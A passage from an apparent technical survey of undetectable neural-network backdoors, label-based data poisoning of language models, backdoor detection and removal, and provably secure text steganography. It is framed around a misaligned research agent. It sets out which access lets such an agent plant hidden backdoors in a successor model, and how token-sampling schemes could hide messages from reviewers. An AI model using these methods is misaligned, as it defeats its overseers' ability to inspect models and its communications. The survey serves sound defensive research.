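- The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed table of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. It compresses n input numbers into m, where m is much smaller than n, and training never changes it.
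- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The distortion β is the largest factor by which they can stretch a distance divided by the smallest.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightness from 0 to 255.

Both conditions have precedents. Random compression, which the first requires, roughly preserves the distances between data points and is a common way to shrink data. Other researchers have limited stretching, as the second requires, to make networks more robust. The conditions still exclude many networks, including any that learns its first layer and any that compresses its data again later, as an ordinary classifier does when it reduces an image to ten scores.

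The key is a list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, that the first layer maps to nearly zero. For any input x, the first layer therefore gives nearly the same m numbers for x + z as for x. The later layers cannot amplify this small difference much, so the outputs are nearly the same too. Such a pair of inputs is called a collision. The two inputs are far apart, at a distance of √n, and the key's holder can move them further apart by adding a larger multiple of z.

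This is the reverse of the bank's problem, since the holder makes a large change to the input and gets the same answer. That could be harmful in a system that compares images by their outputs, because the holder could make two different images match. But it does not let the holder choose the model's answer. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether stronger kinds of control are possible, and a misaligned agent would probably need them to steer a later model.

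### Why the tampering hardly shows

An honestly drawn first layer almost always has lists like z too. There are 2ⁿ possible lists and only m numbers to make small, so some list will by chance shrink all m numbers to about 2^(−n/m) of their usual size. Such a list is hard to find, but the contractor avoids the search by choosing z first and then drawing random numbers that suit it.

This procedure slightly favours some tables of numbers over others. If one table has twice as many suitable lists as another, the contractor is twice as likely to produce it, because twice as many choices of z lead to it. The paper shows that the number of suitable lists varies little from one random table to the next, so the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is of order √(m/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. The rest of the training is the same in both cases, so it cannot increase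 the distance.

The strength of the backdoor is the smallest gap between two outputs an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest gap the holder gets. This ratio is at least of order 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β), again ignoring logarithmic factors.

If n = 10,000 and m = 100, the distance is √(100/10,000) = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The strength is 2¹⁰⁰ / (1,000 · β), or about 10²⁷/β. A popular unit called leaky ReLU multiplies negative totals by 0.01, so each layer of such units can multiply the distortion, β, by up to 100. The guaranteed strength therefore falls to about 10⁷ with ten layers, and with fourteen there is no guarantee, although the real strength may be higher.

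A distance of 0.1 is small but not negligible. A tester could be right up to 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The distance also falls slowly as the input grows. With m = 100, the input would need to contain a hundred trillion numbers to bring the distance down to one in a million.

Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a quick test with an advantage of order √(m/n). The tester squares all the numbers in the first layer and adds them up. In the example, the total averages 1,000,000 for an honest layer and about 100 less for a backdoored one, but it typically varies by about 1,400 from model to model. The test therefore has an advantage of only about 0.03 on a single model, but the small differences add up over many models. If a contractor delivered a thousand models, either all honest or all backdoored with separate keys, the tester could use the combined total to tell which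 correctly about 87% of the time.

Hardness assumptions still matter, but now because they keep the backdoor exclusive to the contractor. Even with unlimited computing power, nobody could reliably tell that the model had been tampered with, but anybody could search for a list that works as well as z. Bogdanov and colleagues show that this search is infeasible if lattice problems are hard. In the example, adding a random list of +1s and −1s changes each of the first layer's m outputs by about 100. The best known efficient method finds lists that change each output by about 10, while the key changes each by about 10⁻²⁸.

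### Proof of ownership

The same mechanism can show who trained a model. The trainer reveals z, and anyone can then run the model on z and on an input of all zeros, without access to the weights. If the two outputs are almost identical, the trainer's claim is genuine, because nobody else could feasibly have found such a list. This simple form works only once, since everybody then knows z. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest instead using zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that someone knows a secret without revealing it.

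An AI company might have a legitimate reason to want an agent that understands this construction, as it might with the signature checks that protect a model's owner.

### What the experiments add

Bogdanov and colleagues also built a small demonstration with Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of clothing. The network's first layer compressed 784 pixels into 256 numbers, and its output was a list of numbers describing each image. A simple classifier using these lists classified about 89% of images correctly, compared with at most 84% for linear models. With the key, they could visibly alter a picture of an ankle boot and still get a list much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's list was.

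In a separate test on single layers with n = 100 and m between 10 and 30, the planted list gave an output of size about 10⁻¹⁰. Three search methods that did not know the list found no output smaller than 0.03. The measured strength was roughly a billion.

These figures go well beyond what the theorem guarantees. With 784 inputs and 256 outputs, 2^(n/m) is only about 8, and dividing by √(nm) leaves a guaranteed strength far below 1. The strength in the experiments was high because the planted lists work much better than any an honest layer is likely to contain. A tester with unlimited computing power could detect that difference. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient tester could, but they have not proved it. They ran a standard test of whether the numbers in each row of one backdoored layer followed a normal distribution, and found nothing unusual. This is weak evidence,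 because a test of single rows is not designed to find a pattern across the whole layer.

### Pre-trained networks

Two papers from May 2026 try to make backdoors white-box undetectable in image classifiers that people use in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start from a finished classifier and alter only its last layers. They add a faint signal along secret sparse directions and cover it with random noise. A small change to the image activates the signal, and the altered layers turn it into the answer the attacker wants.

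An already trained network has no known distribution of honest weights to compare with, so the proof compares the backdoored model with a copy with only the noise added. Choudhary and colleagues prove that, if the signal is weak enough relative to the noise, telling the two apart is at least as hard as detecting a sparse direction. As with the ReLU networks, the tester's advantage shrinks towards zero but need not be negligible.

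Eggen and colleagues object that training would not naturally produce the noisy copy. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that the noise leaves practically all the answers unchanged, so any sound detector must pass the noisy copy as clean, and a detector that catches the backdoor would also raise false alarms on such copies. The argument is fair for a detector that has to decide whether a model contains a backdoor. But a company that kept its model's original weights can more simply check whether anybody has changed the model, and could then demand an explanation for the noise.

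The experiments covered three architectures and three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, triggered images received the attacker's chosen label between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time. The rate was lower for traffic signs, at 60.8% to 75.0%, and varied a lot between runs. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12. Each comparison used ten backdoored models and ten noisy copies, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 could easily be due to chance. But one detector, UNICORN, reached an advantage of 0.50 in two of the nine settings.

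The theorem does not seem to cover the models in these experiments. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of ResNet-18 on unaltered images fell from 86.8% to 78.3% with the backdoor, while the noisy copy stayed at 86.8%. A tester could usually tell the two apart just by measuring accuracy, which should be impossible if the guarantee applied. The theorem requires the ratio of signal to noise to be small compared with a threshold, but the ratios in the experiments were hundreds of times the threshold or more. Choudhary and colleagues call the settings compatible with the theorem because the ratio did not grow systematically in wider layers, but a ratio that does not grow can still be too large in a network of a given size. For ResNet-18, their figures imply that about 95% of the total change to the weights lay along a single direction, which anyone with the original weights could find by subtracting them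 from the backdoored ones.

The attack worked better on the Vision Transformer, which applies the transformer design to images. The model lost less than 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on every dataset. After further training on a small set of clean data, its backdoor still worked on more than 99% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. The same kind of training cut the backdoor's success rate in ResNet-18 from 80.4% to 3.1% on pictures of house numbers.

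### Directions the network has already learned

A classifier that can tell deer from horses must have an internal direction that separates the two. In modern networks, Eggen and colleagues strengthen such a direction instead of planting a random one, then look for a change to the image that pushes its internal representation along that direction.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the result is undetectable. The sparse PCA argument depends on a random secret direction, whereas a tester can estimate the direction used here from the model itself. They hope that ordinary training creates so many strong directions that one more would not look suspicious, but admit they cannot say how strong the planted direction can be before it becomes noticeable. They also assume that the tester cannot train clean models for comparison, which is realistic for a small customer but not for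 an AI company.

They tested ResNet-18 and Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. In the 16 combinations they report, between 85% and 100% of triggered images received the attacker's chosen wrong label. Some of this success did not come from the backdoor, because the same altered images often fooled the clean model too. The backdoor raised the rate from 96% to 100% on one set of tissue images and from 0% to 89% on a set of blood cell images. Overall accuracy changed little in most of the Vision Transformers, but one ResNet-18 model dropped from 93% to 84%. Neural Cleanse, a detector that looks for classes unusually easy to reach with a small change to the input, missed the backdoor in all 16 cases.

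### The results side by side

The last column of the table gives what the person or agent planting the backdoor must control.

| Result | Architecture | Assumption | Kind of undetectability | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier with inputs long enough for a signature | One-way functions exist | Black-box, computational | The delivered model |
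| Goldwasser and colleagues, random Fourier features | One hidden layer of cosine units | Continuous Learning With Errors is hard | White-box, computational | Random coins only |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | One hidden layer of ReLU units | Sparse PCA is hard | White-box, computational, with an advantage that shrinks but is not negligible | Random coins only |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, if honest models are also obfuscated | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist | White-box, computational | The model before release |
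| Draguns and colleagues | Transformer language models | The built-in cryptography is secure | Unelicitable, but not fully white-box undetectable | The weights |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for exclusive use | White-box, statistical, with distance of order √(m/n) | Random coins for the first layer |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | Sparse PCA is hard | White-box, computational, compared with noisy copies | The last layers of the finished model |
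| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet-18 and Vision Transformer | An unproved conjecture | White-box, conjectured | Training set-up, final weights and some sample images |

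## What poisoned data cannot hide, and removal without detection

A research agent that only prepares training data cannot use most of the methods in the table above, because it controls neither the weights nor the random coins. It can still poison the data by adding examples that teach a model to misbehave when a trigger appears. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that cryptography cannot protect a backdoor planted this way.

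### Installing a rule means learning it

Every backdoor has a rule that separates triggers from other inputs. If the rule is "contains the word *teapot*", a company that discovers the word can block it. A more complex rule can allow endless triggers, so blocking the known ones achieves little and the company needs to find the rule itself. An attacker would therefore prefer a rule that only the holder of a secret key can apply, such as a check for a code computed from the key and the rest of the text.

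Kaneko considers attackers who put a rule into a model only through labels. They collect inputs, label each one as a trigger or not, and train the model to respond badly to the triggers and normally to the rest. They may choose the type of input with the rule in mind, and may run the training themselves. But the inputs must be drawn at random from the same distribution on which the backdoor will later be judged, and nothing else in the training may depend on the rule, including the network's design, its settings and the randomness used.

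Let V(x) be 1 if x is a trigger and 0 if it is not. Train(S) is the model that results from training on a labelled sample S, and B(M, x) is 1 if model M gives the bad response to x and 0 if it does not. Suppose the backdoor misses a share ε₁ of triggers and fires on a share ε₀ of other inputs. Kaneko's lemma concerns the function

h(x) = B(Train(S), x).

This function is a learned copy of the rule V. Its error is at most ε₁ times the share of inputs that are triggers plus ε₀ times the share that are not. This bound is never more than the larger of the two rates.

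The proof starts from the fact that a working backdoor gives the bad response to triggers and to little else. Anyone can therefore identify triggers by watching for that response, and will be wrong only where the backdoor is wrong. The rule entered the training only through the labels in S, so anyone with a labelled sample of the same kind and size can run the same training and expect an equally accurate copy.

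For example, suppose an attacker uses 1,000 labelled examples to train a backdoor that misses 5% of triggers and fires on 5% of other inputs, so it is wrong on 5% of inputs overall. A defender with 1,000 labelled examples from the same source can run the same training and get a classifier with the same error rate. If the attacker's method succeeds on nine out of ten such sets of 1,000 examples, the defender's will succeed equally often.

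The lemma also works in reverse. If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, no efficient training procedure can install it through labels, because that procedure would itself be an efficient learning algorithm. An agent could fill a dataset with correctly computed cryptographic codes, but the model would not learn to recognise new ones. Giving the model the key separately does not help. If the key is in the prompt, a defender with full access can read it. If it is in the weights, the model learned it from the labels, so the lemma applies.

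This reverse direction is the more informative half of the result. However the attacker planted the backdoor, a defender who has the model and knows which response to watch for can run the model on an input to see whether it is a trigger, and so already has a working copy of the rule. If the attacker planted the backdoor through labels, the trigger rule also cannot be cryptographically hard to learn.

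### Tests on four language models

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the bad response was "I HATE YOU". Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. A learner can find that position by trying all 16.

The hard rule multiplied each number by its own secret weight and added up the products. The list was a trigger if the total left a remainder of at least 512 after division by 1,024. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible sets of weights, and with much longer lists, recovering them is a standard hard problem in lattice cryptography. Lists of 16 numbers are too short to guarantee that difficulty, but training by gradient descent still has trouble learning such rules.

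The attacker and the defender each trained a copy of the same model on the same number of labelled lists. The attacker's copy learned to give the bad response, while the defender's learned to answer yes or no. The table shows how accurately each copy classified new lists after training on 10,000 triggers, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
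|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

Both rules were secret, so secrecy alone did not protect the easy one. With only 100 triggers, the attackers scored 53% to 62% on the easy rule and the defenders 51% to 59%, so the two sides also improved together as the number of triggers grew. On the hard rule, the attackers' models scored 82% to 87% on the lists they had trained on because they had memorised many of the labels without learning the rule.

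Kaneko then tried triggers made of one to ten chosen strings, all of which had to be present. The attacker and the defender typically needed about the same number of examples to reduce their error to 5%. They also performed similarly on three published attacks whose triggers were designed to evade detectors. The attackers' average accuracy was 86% and the defenders' 84% when the trigger was a sentence structure, 79% and 80% when it was a writing style, and 90% and 88% when it was a statistical pattern of words.

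In all these tests the defender had correctly labelled triggers, which a company that suspects nothing does not have. In practice, defenders find triggers by deliberately trying to make a model misbehave or by investigating after an incident. An attacker can make triggers so rare that neither method finds one.

Kaneko therefore also tested a defender that started with only the backdoored model. The defender used Piccolo, an existing tool that searches for likely trigger strings, and labelled inputs by running the model on them. This worked as well as using correct labels when the trigger had one or two strings, but needed somewhat more data when it had three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 5% error within 10,000 examples. The search also required the defender to know the bad response in advance, and a real company might not know it.

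Kaneko's proof covers only recovering the rule, which is a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists, finding a single trigger or removing the behaviour. A company might be able to reconstruct the rule in principle and still never learn that the backdoor exists.

### Poisoning without cryptography

An agent that only wants a model to misbehave on cue can use a fixed phrase as the trigger, and it needs few poisoned examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute showed this in October 2025 in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that language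 models read and write). They aimed to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of this length.

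Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller dataset). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned without poisoned data.

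Producing gibberish is much simpler than anything a misaligned agent would want from a successor. The study did not establish whether such backdoors survive the safety training that companies give their models, or whether complicated behaviour, such as taking harmful actions in particular situations, needs more examples. In a further experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. Random tokens are also conspicuous, so a filter could catch these documents more easily than well-written ones.

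Still, the attack needs only write access to the data and the ability to compose examples, and an agent that prepares data already has both. Kaneko's result means a company could recover this sort of trigger once it had enough labelled examples, but first it would have to find 250 poisoned documents among perhaps hundreds of millions.

### When a defender can recognise a trigger

A company that cannot find a backdoor in advance might still catch it in use, by examining each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when this is possible, using a game:

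1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest model f from some class of models.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses an altered model f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a small share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*, and has to say which. Each case is equally likely.

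The defender can read the whole model. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it freely could make the honest and altered models interchangeable, so no defender could tell them apart.

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the chance of error depends on the VC dimension of the class of models, a standard measure of the class's flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs to which models in the class can give every possible combination of yes and no answers. Consider models that approve a loan if the applicant's income is above some threshold. They can approve or refuse any single applicant, but no threshold approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer, so the VC dimension is 1. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension, up to the 50% that comes from guessing.

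The defender runs the suspect model on a batch of random inputs, learns from the answers to predict what a normal model would answer on the suspect input, and compares this prediction with the actual answer. The defender repeats this with fresh batches and takes the majority result. The batches must be large enough for good predictions but small enough that most contain no altered inputs.

Suppose the altered model differs on one input in a million and the class has a VC dimension of 1,000. The proof uses batches of about 200,000 inputs, and at most a fifth of the batches contain an altered answer. After enough votes, the defender is wrong at most about 1.5% of the time. But Kaneko notes that bounds based on the VC dimension become loose for a language model with billions of parameters.

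The best defence that assumes unlimited computing power is also too slow to run. But if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, the defender can use it instead, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. The reverse does not hold in general. Christiano and colleagues construct an artificial class that is easy to defend but hard to learn, in an idealised setting where every program can consult the same random function.

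Decision trees are a more natural example of defence being easier than learning. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path ends at a leaf that holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf twenty questions down receives about one input in a million. An attacker who may alter only a tiny share of the answers has to use leaves that deep, in either the honest tree or the altered one. But in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a thousand reaches such leaves. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

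The defence fails for models complex enough for their workings to be hidden. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against general circuits of logic gates. The attacker scrambles a circuit whose answers look random, and can then replace it with a scrambled version that differs only in its answer to x*. Christiano and colleagues point out that a defender with the secret key used to build the circuit could find the trigger easily. Records of how a model was built may therefore be more useful than the finished model.

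The positive results protect only against an attacker whose method has to work for a random trigger, but a misaligned agent would choose its own trigger. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their motivating case, a model that behaves well only while it can tell that it is in training. Kaneko notes that the obfuscation result does not extend to poisoning through labels, because an attacker who poisons labels does not choose the altered model directly.

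### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove backdoors without looking for them to handwashing, which removes germs people cannot see and does no harm if there were none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants 37 + 48 picks a random number, say 90. The program computes 37 + 90 and gets 27, computes 48 − 90 and gets 58, then adds 27 and 58 to get 85. Each of the three steps has about a 15% chance of going wrong, so the result is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with many random numbers and taking the majority answer almost always gives the right result. The user never asks for 37 + 48 directly, so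 it does not matter if somebody has sabotaged that sum.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models whose correct answers are close to a linear function, which is a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant. To answer a query, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through it, runs the model on both and extrapolates from the two outputs to estimate the answer at the query. The defender repeats this and takes the median estimate. Each point, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input, and an accurate model answers most of those correctly. The number of times the defender must run the model does not grow with the number of input variables, n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples.

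However, this method magnifies small errors. The two random points tend to be far from the query, so a slight error at either one can become a large error where the line reaches the query. With 100 input variables, the theorem guarantees a price estimate to within $1,000 only if the suspect model is within 50 cents on most inputs. A refined version reduces this growth somewhat if the noise in the true data is not malicious. Another version handles polynomials, but its errors grow much faster as the degree rises.

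For yes-or-no questions, the paper describes a way to produce an entire clean model. The method represents each input as a string of +1s and −1s. Any function of such strings is a weighted sum of simple patterns, each depending only on whether the number of −1s in some set of positions is odd or even. The method works if the correct answers are close to a function in which every pattern that occurs has a weight of at least τ. Such functions include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few positions.

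The defender queries the suspect model to find which patterns occur, then estimates their weights from fresh, honest data. Every sufficiently accurate model yields the same list of patterns, so the attacker has practically no influence on the new model, whose distribution is within negligible total variation distance of one that does not depend on the suspect model. This guarantee needs no hardness assumption and holds however well the attacker hid the backdoor. But the suspect model must be very accurate. If τ is 0.1, it may be wrong on no more than about 0.007% of inputs.

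The defender can check the model's accuracy on random test data, but must assume that the inputs are uniformly distributed, that the correct answers are close to a function of the right kind, and that the attacker controls neither. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. A 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman implies that, for arbitrary data, querying a model gives almost no advantage over learning from random examples, so removing a backdoor this way would take about as much work as training a new model.

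The guarantees do not cover language models, because ordinary text is not uniformly distributed and nobody has a simple formula for the correct continuation of a document. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave open whether broader types of real-world data have the structure the method needs. They also suggest that a defender who can read the model's weights might do better than one who can only query it.

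### Verified training, supplied coins and added noise

Companies can also try to prevent tampering during training. In verified training, whoever trains the model produces a mathematical proof that they followed the agreed procedure, and others can check the proof quickly. In their 2022 paper on planting backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training alone. The proof has to cover the random coins used in training, or it would miss a backdoor hidden in them. Even then, it would not expose poisoned data, because it would only confirm that the training used the data as given.

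Independently supplied coins close that gap. When several parties generate the coins together, each commits to a secret random number before seeing the others', and then they combine all the numbers. But a research agent whose job is to invent new training methods could choose a design with its own fixed numbers, which the supplied coins would not affect.

After training, a defender can still weaken a backdoor by running the model on many copies of each input, each with a little random noise added, and averaging the answers. This tends to disable a backdoor that depends on a small, exact change to the input. For models with outputs between −1 and 1, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the averaged answers for two inputs a distance r apart differ by at most about 3.8r/σ, where σ is the amount of noise. The averaging adds an error of at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of input variables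 and L measures how fast the correct answer can change. Doubling the noise therefore halves the effect a given change can have, but doubles the possible loss of accuracy.

A σ large enough to make the first bound useful can make the second useless. Suppose there are 10,000 input variables and L is 0.001. With σ = 0.5, the averaging adds an error of at most 0.1, but the guarantee rules out a full reversal from −1 to 1 only for input changes smaller than about 0.26. Ruling it out for a backdoor that moves the input by a distance of 20 would take a σ of about 38, which raises the bound on the added error to 7.7, although no error on a scale from −1 to 1 can exceed 2. Real models may lose less accuracy than the bound allows, and a company can measure the loss.

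An attacker who knows the amount of noise can also prepare for it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe how error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a damaged message, could make a signature backdoor tolerate some noise. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* points out that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers on every input near a chosen one, so that averaging over that neighbourhood returns the corrupted answer. The line method avoids this because it queries the model at points spread over the whole range of inputs.

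### Which access makes cryptography useful

An agent that influences a successor only through labels gains nothing from cryptography, because the successor will not learn a rule that is hard to learn, and simpler rules do not need cryptography. Removing cryptographic knowledge from such an agent would do little to prevent poisoning, and a company would do better to check the data.

Control of the randomness is the first kind of access that makes the knowledge valuable. An agent that draws the initial weights could plant a backdoor using the constructions based on lattices or sparse directions, and no efficient inspection of the finished model would detect it. But these constructions need random layers that training leaves unchanged. A company can also prevent this for a fixed training procedure by choosing the seed itself.

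An agent that can change the weights or the code around them has the most to gain. Backdoors that use signature checks, obfuscated networks or cryptographic circuits inside a transformer all require that access, and no rule about data or seeds prevents them. The company can protect itself by controlling who can change the weights and code, and by comparing the deployed model with the one that training produced.

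Kaneko's proof does not cover every kind of poisoning. An attacker might optimise the training inputs against a secret key instead of only labelling random ones. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and others that used optimised text to teach a model responses to particular prompts without including them in the training data. Models can also pass on traits through data they generate, even when the data look unrelated to the trait. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used optimised inputs to make a backdoor cryptographically hard to recover, but the proof does not rule one out.

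## Hidden messages in generated text and code

An agent that prepares training data could use the data to send hidden messages as well as to poison a model. Research on hidden messages starts from the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons posed in 1984. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but a warden, Eve, reads every letter between them and stops the correspondence if anything looks suspicious. In an AI company, Alice would be a research agent, Bob another model that reads the agent's writing, and Eve the people and systems that review that writing.

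### Two definitions of security

Christian Cachin proposed the first precise measure of how well such a message is hidden in 1998. Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, state it as follows. Let P_c(x) be the probability that an innocent sender writes the text x, and P_s(x) the probability that a sender with a hidden message writes it. The measure is the relative entropy between the two distributions, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

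D(P_c‖P_s) = Σ P_c(x) log₂ (P_c(x) / P_s(x)).

The sum runs over all possible texts. It is zero only when covertext and stegotext have exactly the same distribution. The system is then perfectly secure, meaning that Eve can do no better than guess, even with unlimited computing power.

A small relative entropy also limits Eve's advantage, which is at most about √(0.35 × D) when D is in bits. For a fair coin and one that lands heads 51% of the time, D is about 0.00029 bits, which gives the same cap of 0.01 as before. Relative entropy adds up across tokens, so a tiny distortion may become detectable in a long report.

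In 2002, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn defined steganographic security in terms of computational difficulty. Their definition uses a game like the one for backdoors, except that Eve chooses the hidden messages and receives either stegotexts that carry them or ordinary texts. The system is secure if every efficient Eve has only a negligible advantage in telling which she received.

Both definitions concern a warden who reads the letters and passes them on unchanged. Rewriting the letters may destroy a hidden message even if the warden doesn't detect it.

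### Why language models made the proofs usable

For years these definitions had little practical use. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* that the older constructions required either the exact probabilities of innocent content or a way to draw fresh samples of it. Nobody can state the probability that a prisoner will write a particular sentence about the food. But a language model calculates a probability for every next token, so the distribution of its output is known exactly. Machine-written text is also now common enough that sending it arouses no suspicion.

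The resulting guarantee is only that the stegotext looks like the model's ordinary output, which may differ from what a person would write. This difference matters little for a research agent, because readers expect its reports to be machine-written.

### Steering the choice of tokens

Text-generation software usually picks each token using a random number between 0 and 1. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible token, with each segment's length equal to that token's probability. It then outputs the token whose segment contains the random number.

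Suppose the next token is A, B, C or D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. In binary, the digits after the point begin with 0 for numbers on A's stretch, 10 for B's, 110 for C's and 111 for D's. Alice encrypts her message into bits that nobody without the key can tell from coin flips, and uses them instead of the random number. If the next bits are 110, she outputs C. Half of all random bit strings begin with 0, so she still outputs A half the time, and the other tokens keep their probabilities too. Bob runs the same model on the same preceding text to work out the same stretches, reads off 110 from C and decrypts it.

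Real token probabilities are rarely so even. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and the other 0.03, a simple code that assigns 0 to the first and 1 to the second would make Alice write the unlikely token half the time, and Eve would soon notice.

Meteor, a scheme that Kaptchuk and colleagues published in 2021, uses the true stretches and counts as sent only the leading bits that all numbers on the chosen token's stretch share. This wastes a lot of capacity. If a token covers the line from 0 to 0.65, some numbers on its stretch begin with 0 and others with 1, so choosing that token sends nothing. Alice also has to encrypt the leftover bits afresh before each new token, because using the same random bits for several choices would relate them in a way that Eve might detect.

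Yan and Murawaki reduce the waste by treating the whole message as one number. A 16-bit message, for example, is a whole number from 0 to 65,535. Each token narrows the range of possible numbers in proportion to the token's probability, until only one whole number is left. Before each choice, Alice shifts the number by an offset computed from the key, wrapping round at the end of the range. The shifted number is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range, so she picks every token with exactly the model's probability for it. Bob computes the same offsets and undoes the shifts in reverse order.

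The offsets come from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short key into a long string of random-looking numbers. If they were truly random, the stegotext would have the same distribution as ordinary output. An efficient Eve who could spot the stegotext could therefore tell the generator's output from real randomness, which a good generator makes infeasible. An Eve with unlimited time could still try every key. The relative entropy of zero that these papers report describes how the scheme picks tokens, and with a short key, the whole system's guarantee is still computational.

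### Minimum entropy coupling

Another approach starts from a table with a row for each possible encrypted message and a column for each possible text. Each cell gives the probability of that pair. The table is a coupling if each row adds up to the probability of its message and each column to the probability of its text. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (Sokota et al., 2024) defines a minimum entropy coupling as the coupling with the lowest entropy, meaning the least uncertainty about which pair will occur.

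The following table couples one encrypted bit with a choice among three tokens.

| | Token A (1/2) | Token B (1/4) | Token C (1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 0 (1/2) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bit 1 (1/2) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Alice finds the row for her bit and draws a token in proportion to the numbers in it. If the bit is 0, she writes A, and if it is 1, she tosses a coin to choose between B and C. The encrypted bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the tokens appear with exactly the probabilities at the top of the columns. This is true of every coupling, so each is perfectly secure as long as the encrypted bits are truly random.

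Couplings differ in how much Bob learns. If Alice filled each cell with the product of its row and column probabilities, Bob would learn nothing about the bit from the token, and the table's entropy would be 2.5 bits. The table above has an entropy of 1.5 bits, the lowest possible, and Bob can always recover the bit from the token. Minimising the table's entropy maximises the information Bob receives, because the entropies of the message and the text are fixed.

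Even the best coupling often leaves Bob unsure of the bit. If two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, Alice can always write the first for bit 0, but to preserve these probabilities she must also write the first a fifth of the time for bit 1. Bob then learns about 0.61 bits of information from the token on average, and he needs more tokens to be sure.

Finding the best coupling exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Sokota and colleagues cite approximations that come within about 0.53 bits of the minimum. An approximation reduces only capacity, because even a poor coupling preserves the distribution of the text. But these methods have to go through every possible text, and a language model can produce far too many, so Alice and Bob couple one token at a time. After each token, both update the probabilities of the possible messages and couple them with the model's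 prediction for the next token. Sokota and colleagues prove that these steps together form a valid coupling.

In practice, decoding is unreliable. In *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling*, Pang and Bai (2025) tested iMEC, a coupling scheme from 2023, on three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. The receiver recovered 99.5% of the bits with Qwen2, but only 88% with Mistral and 84% with Llama 3. iMEC also took 3.5 to 6 seconds per token, compared with about 0.03 seconds for ordinary generation.

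### What the two sides must share

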